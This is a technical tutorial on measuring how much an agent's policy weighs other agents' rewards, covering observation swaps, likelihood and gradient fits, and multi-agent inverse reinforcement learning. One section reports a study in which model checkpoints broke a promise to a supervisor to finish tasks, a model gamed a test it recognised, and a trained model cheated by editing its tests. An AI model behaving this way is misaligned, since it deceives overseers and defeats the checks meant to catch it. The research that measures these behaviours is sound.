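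A policy may also place less weight on the other agent's reward as that reward grows. The experimenter can test this by repeating the same difference at different levels, such as 10 against 11 points for the other agent and then 100 against 101. If λ is constant, the log-odds should change by the same amount both times, whereas for an agent that values the logarithm of the other's payoff, the second change should be about a tenth as large as the first.

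### Replacing part of an observation

Most game-playing policies observe positions and objects, not payoffs, but an experimenter can still change what a policy observes about another agent and measure how much the policy's action probabilities change. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure, called counterfactual policy divergence, for agents that played simulated two-against-two football. Each player observed 93 numbers, including the positions and velocities of the ball, its teammate and both opponents.

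At each step of a match, the researchers replaced one part of the observation, such as the teammate's position, with 10 valid alternatives drawn from a fixed distribution. They then compared the policy's action distributions before and after the replacement using the KL divergence. For a policy with a finite set of actions, original observation o and altered observation o′, the divergence from the first distribution to the second is

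KL = Σ_a π(a | o) × log( π(a | o) / π(a | o′) ).

The measure is zero if the replacement changes no probability, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. The researchers could use only policies without memory, because a policy with memory would still retain information about where the teammate had really been.

The ball's position had the largest effect throughout. The effects of the other players' positions levelled off early in training, while the agents mostly chased the ball. They began to grow after about 5 billion steps, when the agents started to spread out. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. A separate test supports the idea that the agents had learned to use their teammates. The researchers gave one player the ball, placed both opponents in front of it and put its teammate on the left or the right, running 100 episodes for each side. After 5 billion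 steps of training, the agent completed 0 passes with its teammate on the left and 31 with its teammate on the right. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56, respectively.

This is good evidence of attention to a teammate, but the divergence doesn't show whether the policy places positive or negative weight on the teammate's reward. Suppose the policy observes what the other agent would earn from option A, and the experimenter raises that amount by 1 point from a level at which the policy chooses A half the time. With β = 2, a policy with λ = 0.5 then chooses A 73% of the time, and a policy with λ = −0.5 chooses it 27% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.12 in both cases. The divergence doesn't show the size of the weight either, because a policy with λ = 0.25 and β = 4 also moves from 50% to 73%.

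A policy that places no weight on others' rewards can also have a large divergence. A footballer has to know where its opponents are to get past them, and the trained policies did respond to the opponents' positions. Teammates also win and lose together, so passing the ball can be the best action for a player with λ = 0.

A divergence of zero shows that the policy does not depend on this part of its observation in the situations tested, but not that λ is zero. For example, a policy may have learned to leave a patch of apples to other agents regardless of where those agents are. If the observation includes the other agent's payoff, the experimenter can learn more by recording which action becomes more likely and by how much, and then fitting the slopes.

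### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A language model can also act on beliefs about rewards that it learned in training, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) changed such beliefs to find out how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may not believe an implausible statement, or it may recognise a test and choose what it thinks the tester wants to see, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the paper's examples. A menu that lists points for "you" and "another agent" has the same problem.

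The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on sets of about 4,600 invented documents, including memos, news articles and papers, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so that the model couldn't imitate the behaviour.

Changing one belief at a time did not work. When the researchers tried it on models trained to please a known party, the models often inferred that this party shared the preference described in the documents. A model that started to write the code the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please users. To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against a second party, such as OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants behaviour f and the leadership wants the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between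 the copies:

gap = log-odds of f (grader wants f, leadership wants the alternative) − log-odds of f (grader wants the alternative, leadership wants f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to checkpoints, saved versions of a model, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. With the opposite beliefs, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

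The comparison between copies matters because both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its rate before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made models more honest regardless of which party the documents said wanted honesty. Comparing a single copy with the original model would have mixed this effect with the effect of the belief.

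To test the method where they knew the answer, the researchers also trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the right party every time. In three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to its weak training. The gap also picked up a difference in training that the researchers had not produced themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a model by reinforcement learning until it learned to cheat by editing its tests. That model's average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model.

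None of these gaps is a λ, because a grader is not another agent with its own reward. The score it gives is the model's own reward, if it is anyone's, so the study comes closer to measuring how strongly the model pursues its own score. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

The following version for another agent's reward is a proposal that Højmark and colleagues did not test. A model chooses between two equally good file formats, A and B, for a project it shares with a partner agent. One copy of the model reads documents in which the partner earns 10 points if the project uses A and nothing if it uses B. Another copy reads documents with these rewards reversed. The model's own score is the same for either format in both sets. Under soft choice, the partner's reward adds 10βλ to the first copy's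 log-odds of choosing A and subtracts 10βλ from the second copy's, so the gap is 20βλ. A second pair of copies reads documents in which the model's own score varies this way instead of the partner's, which gives a gap of 20β. Dividing the first gap by the second gives λ. For example, gaps of 0.6 and 2.4 would mean λ = 0.25.

This calculation needs both beliefs to be equally strong. If the model recalls the partner's points in only half the tasks but its own points in all of them, the estimate will be roughly half the true λ. The inference problem from the grader study would also apply, because a model might conclude that its users or its grader want the partner to do well. The documents would have to rule this out and make clear that the partner can't reciprocate. Giving another pair of copies documents about points credited to an account that nobody uses would show how much the mere mention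 of points changes the choice.

If the two copies behave alike, the model may have no regard for the partner, or it may have failed to absorb the documents or recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a real absence or a poor set-up. In the proposed version, a clear gap for the model's own score would make a poor set-up less likely. Fine-tuning might also have changed the model in other ways, and the researchers did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks.

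### Changing the reward and training further

When a policy cannot see payoffs or read about them, the experimenter can change the partner's reward and retrain the policy. The justification comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change, or has had enough trials to learn it,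 will go left. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, however well it fits, because it doesn't change when the pipe gets wider.

The account also includes a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The experimenter removes that thing's influence on everything else and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in it. The mouse cares about its position only because position leads to cheese. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is. The same test would work for a partner's reward. The experimenter replaces the partner with a scripted player whose behaviour doesn't depend on its reward, so the partner's reward can no longer affect the agent's own. If the agent still adapts to changes in the partner's reward, its regard for the partner isn't just a means to its own reward.

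It is difficult to decide whether "the agent" is the trained policy or the process that trains it. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. They compare a trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most reinforcement learning policies likewise change only if someone retrains them, so by this definition the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not. An experiment that retrains the policy therefore measures the learning process at least as much as the policy.

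Suppose that in Coins, taking the partner's coin no longer loses the partner 2 points, and the experimenter trains two copies of a policy further, one with the old reward and one with the new. If the further training uses joint credit, the action's effect on the total reward rises from −1 to +1, and the second copy learns to take coins that the first leaves. If it uses individual credit, taking the coin is worth +1 to the agent under both rewards, so both copies learn to take it. In that case, the change in the partner's reward doesn't affect the updates as long as the partner's behaviour stays the same. With enough training, these results hold whether the original policy had a λ of 0 or 1, so they reflect the credit rule that the experimenter chose for the further training.

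One reply is that the training process is the right thing to study, and Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is reasonable for someone who has the original training code and wants to know what it rewards, but it doesn't help someone who has only the finished policy and wants to know how it will treat others after training. The objection is also weaker against the tests with visible payoffs, because a language model that changes its choice when the payoffs in its prompt change has adapted without any change to its weights.

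The speed of adaptation mostly reflects how certain the original policy was. In a choice between two actions, the average policy-gradient update to the log-odds of taking a coin is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of taking it. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001, because the policy rarely takes the coin and training therefore rarely samples the changed consequences. A policy that shows no reaction after a short period of joint-credit training may simply have stopped exploring. Under individual credit, no reaction to the partner's reward is the expected result for any starting policy.

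A comparison policy can remove part of this ambiguity. The experimenter takes a policy known to have been trained only on its own reward, matches its starting action probabilities to those of the policy under test, and gives both the same further training. If they adapt at the same rate, the experiment provides no evidence of anything specific to the policy under test. If one adapts faster, the difference comes from what the two networks had already learned, which may be a regard for the partner or only a better ability to recognise the partner's coins.

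## Estimating the weight when the reward functions are known

An auditor who has the frozen policy, a working copy of its environment and the formula for every agent's reward can estimate λ from the policy's ordinary play, without special menus or further training. Researchers who train agents in Coins have all three, as does a company that audits agents in its own simulator. One method is to find the λ that makes the observed actions most probable. Another is to find the λ at which no change to the policy would increase the λ-weighted sum of rewards.

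### Fitting λ by likelihood

The auditor holds the other agents' policies fixed, which turns the game into a decision problem for agent i alone. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Pick a candidate λ and β, and compute the weighted reward U_i at every step.
2. Work backwards from the end of the game to find the value of each action a in each state s: Q(s, a) = E[ U_i + γ V(s′) ], where s′ is the next state and V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)). V is a smoothed maximum that allows for errors the agent will make later.
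3. Turn these values into action probabilities by soft choice.
4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions the agent took.
5. Repeat with other candidates and keep the λ and β with the highest total.

Economists developed this kind of nested calculation independently. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the economists' methods and those of machine learning solve optimisation problems of the same form. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the harder case where the rewards are unknown as well as the weight.

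The auditor needs more than one kind of decision to separate λ from β. Suppose a Coins policy takes its partner's coin 27% of the time when the only alternative is to leave it. The log-odds of taking it are −1, so β(1 − 2λ) = −1. This equation holds for λ = 1 with β = 1, λ = 0.75 with β = 2, and λ = 0.6 with β = 5. A coin of the policy's own colour is worth 1 whatever λ is, so if the policy also takes those coins 88% of the time, β must be 2 and λ must be 0.75.

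The method holds the others' policies fixed, but their actions can still change in response to the agent's. A partner that plays grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still punishes defection in the auditor's calculation, so the auditor does not mistake a selfish agent that cooperates only to avoid punishment for one that has regard for its partner's reward. The calculation needs the right discount factor, however. With γ = 0.9, steady cooperation with such a partner is consistent with λ = 0. An auditor who wrongly assumed γ = 0.4 would conclude that λ is at least 0.15.

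### A fit to human contributions

*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) used this approach on people. In each of ten games, 32 students divided 25 tokens between themselves and a group, without learning what the others had done. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. Each contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and 2 to 12 cents to every other member of a group of two or four. Contributing therefore cost 1 or 3 cents per token, and the minimum λ needed to contribute ranged from 0.06 to 0.5 across the games.

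The best fit was λ = 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01, and β = 1/19 with payoffs in cents. This β implies so much noise that a student with λ = 0 would still contribute 9.6 of the 25 tokens on average whenever a token cost 1 cent. The actual averages in those games were 6.7 to 14.5, so someone who read generosity directly from the contributions would have greatly overestimated it. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996) had already traced excess contributions to a mixture of random variation and a few altruistic players.

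Goeree and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, warm glow, in which people enjoy giving regardless of how much it helps. Warm glow fitted the choices less well than λ did, and adding it to the model with λ did not significantly improve the fit. However, the model with a constant λ predicted that students would contribute 6.4 tokens whether each token brought 6 cents to one other person or 2 cents to each of three, because its prediction depends only on the total benefit to others. Students actually contributed 7.7 tokens on average in the first case and 4.9 in the second. A λ fitted to pairs would therefore probably be too high for larger groups.

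### How well the best weight explains the behaviour

The likelihood method returns a best λ even if no λ explains the policy well. To detect this, the auditor can use a score that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares the predictions of soft choice for a given utility function with those of random choice:

score = max over β of E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ]

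Here π_β is the soft-choice policy for that utility function, and the average is over the observed policy's play. The name comes from the fact that soft choice is the most random behavior that achieves a given expected utility.

Their simplest example is a mouse that sees whether cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Soft choice with the best β gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

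MacDermott and colleagues extend the score to a class of utility functions by taking the highest score in the class. If the class contains U_i for every λ, the λ with the highest score is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, since the term for random choice is the same for every λ. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change its score, because the best β changes to compensate, so the auditor can write the weight either as λ or as an angle.

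The original score allows β to be negative, which would be a serious problem here. A Coins policy that always leaves its partner's coins earns as little reward for itself as possible in those decisions, so the score for λ = 0 with β = −∞ is 0.69, the same as for λ = 1 with β = ∞. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random, and an auditor could also require β to be positive.

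The score also depends on how hard the task is. In a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies did well by accident. An auditor can therefore compare scores for different values of λ in one game, but a lower score in another game doesn't mean the agent pursues its reward less strongly there.

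Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the score assumes a single agent in an otherwise random environment. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. They argue that such problems quickly become too large to compute. Freezing the other mouse's policy avoids this difficulty, but only if the auditor can run that policy and it isn't still learning. Their broader claim is that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Likewise, a fitted λ is the best description among the utility functions the auditor considered, and Goeree and colleagues' results for students show that a description that fits well in pairs may fit worse in groups of four.

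### The gradient method

Step 2 of the likelihood method solves the whole game again for every candidate, which is impractical in large games. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, avoid this by looking for the reward function that makes the policy gradient as small as possible. If a policy is optimal for some reward function, no small change to its parameters raises its expected return, so the policy gradient for that reward is zero.

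When the only unknown is λ, the auditor needs two gradients. Let A be the gradient of agent i's own expected return with respect to its policy parameters, and B the gradient of the others' summed expected return with respect to the same parameters. Both are lists with one number per parameter, and the auditor can estimate them from recorded episodes with the formula that policy-gradient training uses. The gradient for U_i is A + λB. Training on U_i stops changing the policy when

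A + λB = 0.

With many parameters and noisy estimates, usually no λ satisfies this exactly. The auditor then picks the λ that minimises the squared length of A + λB. Setting the derivative, 2⟨A, B⟩ + 2λ⟨B, B⟩, to zero gives

λ = −⟨A, B⟩ / ⟨B, B⟩,

where ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If A = (2, −1) and B = (−4, 0), the estimate is 8/16 = 0.5. What remains of the gradient is (0, −1), so the policy could still improve in a direction that λ doesn't affect.

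Pirotta and Restelli warn that the estimate is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small, and that how small it must be depends on the problem. They also restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Under that restriction, a spiteful policy with λ = −0.5 would be estimated at λ = 0, and the only sign of the error would be the remaining gradient. The formula above has no such restriction. If several agents share one network, training stops when the sum of their gradients is zero, so the auditor has to add up A and B separately across the agents before dividing.

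The gradient can also be zero where a policy's expected return is at a minimum. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli therefore take the rewards that make the gradient zero and choose the one under which departing from the observed policy reduces expected return the most.

### A public-good game

In a small example, the auditor can do the whole calculation by hand. Two players each choose an effort x_i, and both benefit from the total, but each pays for its own effort:

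r_i = b(x_1 + x_2) − c x_i² / 2, with b = 2 and c = 1.

The policy has one parameter, its effort x. Raising x changes the player's own reward at the rate A = b − cx = 2 − x and the partner's at the rate B = b = 2. Setting A + λB to zero gives

x = 2(1 + λ).

Players trained with individual credit therefore settle at x = 2, where each earns 6, and players trained with joint credit settle at x = 4, where each earns 8. If the auditor observes x = 3, then A = −1 and B = 2, so the estimate is λ = 2/4 = 0.5.

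The likelihood method gives the same answer. Apart from a constant, U_i equals −(x − 2(1 + λ))² / 2, so soft choice makes efforts follow a normal distribution with mean 2(1 + λ) and variance 1/β. The maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is the average effort divided by 2, minus 1. If 100 efforts have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.025. Errors spread the efforts out without changing their average, so here they don't bias the estimate.

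### Policies that have not finished training

Both methods assume that training has finished. Suppose a policy starts at x = 0 and learns with joint credit, moving by 0.1 × (A + B) at each step. A second policy starts at x = 6, perhaps because it first imitated generous people, and learns with individual credit, moving by 0.1 × A.

| Training steps | Joint credit: effort | Joint credit: estimated λ | Individual credit: effort | Individual credit: estimated λ |
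|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 0.04 | 3.91 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 2.98 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 3.83 | 0.92 | 2.17 | 0.08 |

After 13 steps, the two policies are almost the same. After seven steps, the estimates indicate the wrong kind of training in both cases. Checking the remaining gradient does not reveal this error, because with a single parameter some λ always makes the gradient exactly zero.

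When a policy has more parameters, unfinished training can make estimates from different situations disagree. Suppose the joint-credit policy also learns a separate effort for a situation with a higher effort cost (c = 4). It learns faster there, and after 13 steps the estimate from that situation is 1.00, while the estimate from the original situation is only 0.49. Pooling them gives 0.74 and leaves a gradient of about (0.51, −0.51). The auditor can't be sure that unfinished training is the cause, since an agent that really cares more about its partner in one situation would produce a similar result. The estimates can also agree before training is finished. If the second situation had a larger benefit (b = 4) instead of a higher cost, both estimates would be 0.49.

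Versions of the policy saved during training would help more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) infers the reward from a sequence of policies, assuming that each update follows the gradient. In the public-good game, suppose one update raises the effort by 0.4 at x = 0 and another raises it by 0.2 at x = 2. Each change is proportional to 2 − x + 2λ, so 2 + 2λ must be twice 2λ, which gives λ = 1 before the policy reaches x = 4. Someone who has only the final policy can't use this method.

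### Agents that barely affect each other

The estimate divides by ⟨B, B⟩, so it becomes unstable when the agent has little effect on the others. If each unit of effort brought the partner only 0.02 instead of 2, an error of 0.05 in A would shift the estimate of λ by 2.5. In the original game, the same error shifts it by 0.025.

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated drivers' social value orientation, which they expressed as an angle. For each candidate angle, their program predicts a car's path and compares it with the path the car actually takes. In a simulated motorway merge, they gave one car a true angle of 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars were far apart, converged quickly on the true value once one car had to make room for the other, and drifted away after the merge. They had to estimate the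 reward functions from human driving data, so errors in those functions could also distort the angles they estimated for real drivers.

B can also be zero because the agent has already raised the others' return as far as it can. Pirotta and Restelli's version handles this case correctly by putting all the weight on the others. But it also puts all the weight on the others when a half-trained policy can't affect them, so the auditor must first check that the agent has some influence. In two-player games where every λ fits a fully trained policy, a half-trained policy produces a precise but meaningless estimate of −1 if the players share a reward, or 1 if their rewards sum to a constant.

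### Policies that almost always make the same choice

In the public-good game, a small change in λ leads to a small change in effort. A choice between two actions works differently. Suppose a Coins policy takes its partner's coin with probability p. Its single parameter is the log-odds of taking it, so A = p(1 − p) and B = −2p(1 − p), and the estimate is

λ = −A/B = 0.5

for every p between 0 and 1. An agent without errors would mix the two actions only if it were indifferent between them, and the gradient method treats any mixing as a sign of indifference. A policy trained with joint credit that takes the coin only once in a thousand decisions still gets an estimate of 0.5, although its λ is 1. Its gradients are also tiny, about 0.001 and −0.002, so noise in the recorded episodes can easily swamp them.

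Pirotta and Restelli add randomness to policies that never vary. This works for the public good, where random variation around an effort of 3 leaves A and B unchanged. In the coin decision, the added randomness only changes p, and the estimate stays at 0.5.

The likelihood method has a related problem. For a policy that never takes the coin, the best β is infinite, and the fit gives only the lower bound of 0.5 on the weight. If the policy does take the coin on rare occasions, those cases could narrow the range, but they are a weak basis for an estimate. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) derives an error bound for recovered rewards that grows with the inverse of the smallest action probability. A very small probability may also just mean that the policy was trained for longer.

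A simpler score is enough for such policies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents by the share of steps on which they take an optimal action. An auditor can compute this share for each candidate λ and report the whole range over which it is highest. For three of the students in Goeree and colleagues' study, only a range can be reported, because they contributed no tokens in any of the ten games. If they made no errors, their λ could be any number up to 0.06, including any negative number. The researchers left them out of the individual estimates.

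## Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward functions are unknown

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks fill a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Suppose one cook often passes onions to the other. It may want the other cook to succeed, it may want the soup for itself, or its training may have rewarded it for passing onions. An auditor can tell these motives apart if they know every agent's reward formula. Otherwise, they have to infer both the rewards and λ, the weight the cook places on the other's reward, from the same behaviour.

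Suppose passing an onion is worth e to the cook and v to its partner. With β = 1, the log-odds of passing are e + λv. If the cook passes the onion 73% of the time, then e + λv = 1. With v = 1, the cook could be selfish and enjoy passing (e = 1, λ = 0), or not care about passing and value its partner's reward as much as its own (e = 0, λ = 1). It could also be spiteful but enjoy passing enough to do it anyway (e = 2, λ = −1).

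Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for reward functions that would explain observed behaviour, and it faces a similar ambiguity even with a single agent. For any function φ of the state, adding γφ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel over an episode. For example, suppose φ is 1 while an onion lies on the partner's side of the counter and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the cook gets an extra 0.9 points for passing an onion. If the partner uses it at the next step, the cook loses 1 point, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. An observer can't tell whether the cook's reward function includes this bonus and penalty.

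Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, encountered the same difficulty with social motives. They simulated a search-and-rescue team of a Medic, who can call for help, and an Explorer. The Explorer's true reward gave a weight of 0.25 to approaching a Medic who had called, 0.25 to searching and 0.5 to evacuating victims. They inferred these weights under three assumptions about what the Explorer believed the Medic wanted. Their estimates of the weight on approaching the Medic were 0.01, 0.26 and 0.62. The 0.62 estimate reproduced the Explorer's responses to calls almost exactly (a score of 6.45 against 6.50), while the nearly correct 0.26 reproduced them less well (4.24).

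### Recovering one reward function per agent

Most multi-agent IRL methods look for a separate reward function for each agent. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an influential one, MA-AIRL. For each agent, it trains an imitating policy together with a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the expert's. The discriminator computes

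D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where q is the imitator's probability of the action and f is a learned function. The imitator learns to fool the discriminator, and f gradually comes to measure how good each action is for the expert. To remove the ambiguity about φ, Yu and colleagues split f into a reward estimate and a separate term of the form γh(next state) − h(current state).

In a competitive game where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to stop it, the recovered rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.694 with the true ones, compared with 0.445 for an earlier imitation method. But λ depends on the relative scale of the agents' rewards, which correlation doesn't measure. If the method doubled one agent's recovered rewards, the correlation would stay at 0.694, while the λ on those rewards needed to explain the other agent's behavior would halve.

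Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid training an imitator against a discriminator. For each agent, they learn the value of its own actions, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. They turn these values into a policy that chooses higher-valued actions more often, and fit that policy to the demonstrations. They then recover the average reward for an action by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action's value.

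The demonstrations came from trained neural networks, so the study is closer to an audit than most work in this area. In one game, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or stand on purple gems at the same time for six times as much. The learned policies earned 13.05 points on average, compared with 14.42 for the experts. In Overcooked, the learned policies earned 13.23, compared with 24.3 for the experts.

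Neither method estimates λ. The function each recovers for agent i corresponds to U_i, which already includes any weight the agent puts on the others' rewards. Estimating λ would also require separating the agent's own reward from its regard for others, and the Overcooked task used by Haynam and colleagues would not help with this. Both cooks receive 10 points when either delivers a soup, so every λ above −1 leads to the same best policy.

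### The set of rewards that fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the set of all reward functions under which the observed policies are an equilibrium, instead of picking one such function.

For a stag hunt in which both players always choose the stag, this set is very large. The observation shows only that neither player would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. It doesn't constrain what the players would earn if both chose the hare. If the payoffs were known to be 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same observation would show that λ is no lower than −1/4, but when the payoffs are unknown, it gives no such bound.

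Occasional errors reveal more, because they show how strongly a player prefers one action. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to the quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent chooses softly given the others' policies. In their example, both players earn A if they hunt the stag together and D if both choose the hare. If only one hunts the stag, it earns C and the other earns B. One player has β = 0.5 and chooses the stag 78% of the time, and the other has β = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. Assuming that the players have the same payoffs and that the observer knows both values of β, the log-odds give two equations:

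0.89 × (A − B) − 0.11 × (D − C) = 2.53

0.78 × (A − B) − 0.22 × (D − C) = 2.09

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1, which matches the true payoffs of A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0.

These differences are what a player gains by changing its own action. To estimate λ, the observer also needs to know what the partner gains. When a player switches to the stag while its partner is already hunting it, the partner's reward rises from C to A, and the two equations don't determine A − C. Payoffs of A = 5, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 1 fit just as well as the true ones, but with them the partner gains 5 points instead of 3.

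Rewards are hard to recover in general because a reward function can assign a different number to every combination of the agents' actions, while each policy only gives probabilities for one agent's own actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the observer can recover rewards up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each player's action contributes separately to the reward. This result doesn't help the observer infer λ, because the selfish policy is optimal in a zero-sum game for every λ below 1.

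### Observing the same agent in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose to learn more by watching each agent with different partners. They give each agent its own λ_i and express it as the altruism level λ_i(n − 1). They assume that the agents know one another's rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others, and that an agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action.

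The last assumption means that an agent's action never changes what another agent earns at that moment. It can only lead to a state in which the other agent earns more or less. To fit this model, Coins would need a state recording that red has just taken a blue coin, and blue would lose its 2 points in that state. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that a richer state can represent any such interaction.

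In a quantal response equilibrium, agent i's policy then satisfies

(1/β) log π_i(a | s) = r_i(s, a) + λ_i × Σ_k r̄_k(s) + γ E[V_i(s′) | s, a] − V_i(s).

Here r̄_k(s) is the average reward that agent k earns in state s under its own policy, the sum runs over the other agents, and V_i is agent i's value of a state. The term with λ_i is the same for all of agent i's actions in state s, so λ_i affects the choice between them only through V_i at the states that may follow. If γ = 0, λ_i therefore can't be inferred from agent i's behaviour.

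If the auditor observes only one group, every agent's behaviour has a selfish explanation. Define a new reward for each agent as

r_i′(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + λ_i × Σ_k r̄_k(s)

and set every λ to zero. The equation gives exactly the same policies. Even if the auditor knows the altruism levels, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one group leaves the rewards ambiguous in the way that φ made the onion cook's reward ambiguous.

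In a second group, the other agents' average rewards usually change, so the same r_i′ no longer works. Suppose the onion cook works with cook 2, who gains 1 point from an onion, and then with cook 3, who has no use for one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β = 1 and ignore discounting. The first cook passes onions to cook 2 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0) and to cook 3 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4). Then

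e + λ = 1.0 and e = 0.4,

so λ is 0.6. A cook that merely enjoyed passing onions would pass them equally often to both.

The auditor also has to infer what an onion is worth to each partner from the partner's behaviour alone. This is why every agent has to appear in at least two groups. It also means that the estimate of λ depends on the assumption that all agents share the same β. If cook 2 makes more errors than cook 1, so that its β is half as large, its preferences look half as strong as they are. The auditor would conclude that an onion is worth 0.5 points to cook 2 and estimate λ at 1.2 instead of 0.6.

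### The rank condition and the theorem

Villin and Dimitrakakis state how different two groups have to be. With the partners' policies fixed, each action of agent i leads from each state to the next with certain probabilities. Write T_a for the table of these probabilities in the first group and T_a′ for the table in the second. The condition concerns the matrix that has one block row for each action a:

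[ I − γT_a , I − γT_a′ ]

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix has two columns for every state, and its rank, the number of independent columns, must be one less than the number of columns. In a game with 512 states, it must therefore be 1,023. It can't be 1,024, because adding a constant to all values in one group and subtracting it from all values in the other always cancels out. The condition ensures that no other change in the two sets of values cancels in this way.

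Under their theorem, if each of n + 1 agents appears in two groups that satisfy this condition, the behaviour identifies every altruism level exactly and every reward function up to a constant. To prove this, they suppose that one agent's λ changes and look for another change that would hide it. They argue that the rank condition prevents a change in the agent's values from doing so. They then rule out a change in the agent's own reward and, finally, in the other agents' rewards.

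Partners can have the same rewards and still behave differently, which leaves a gap in the argument about the agent's own reward. According to that argument, a change in that reward could hide the new λ only if the partners' average rewards were the same in both groups, and this would require identical policies.

Three cooks who work in pairs provide a counterexample. At each step, each cook either works or rests. If both work, soup is ready at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. Cooks 2 and 3 are selfish and get 1 point whenever soup is ready, but cook 2 loses 0.2 points for each step of work and cook 3 loses 0.4. With γ = 0.9 and β = 5, cook 2 works 92% of the time when paired with cook 1, and cook 3 works 80%. The three pairs satisfy the rank condition for every cook.

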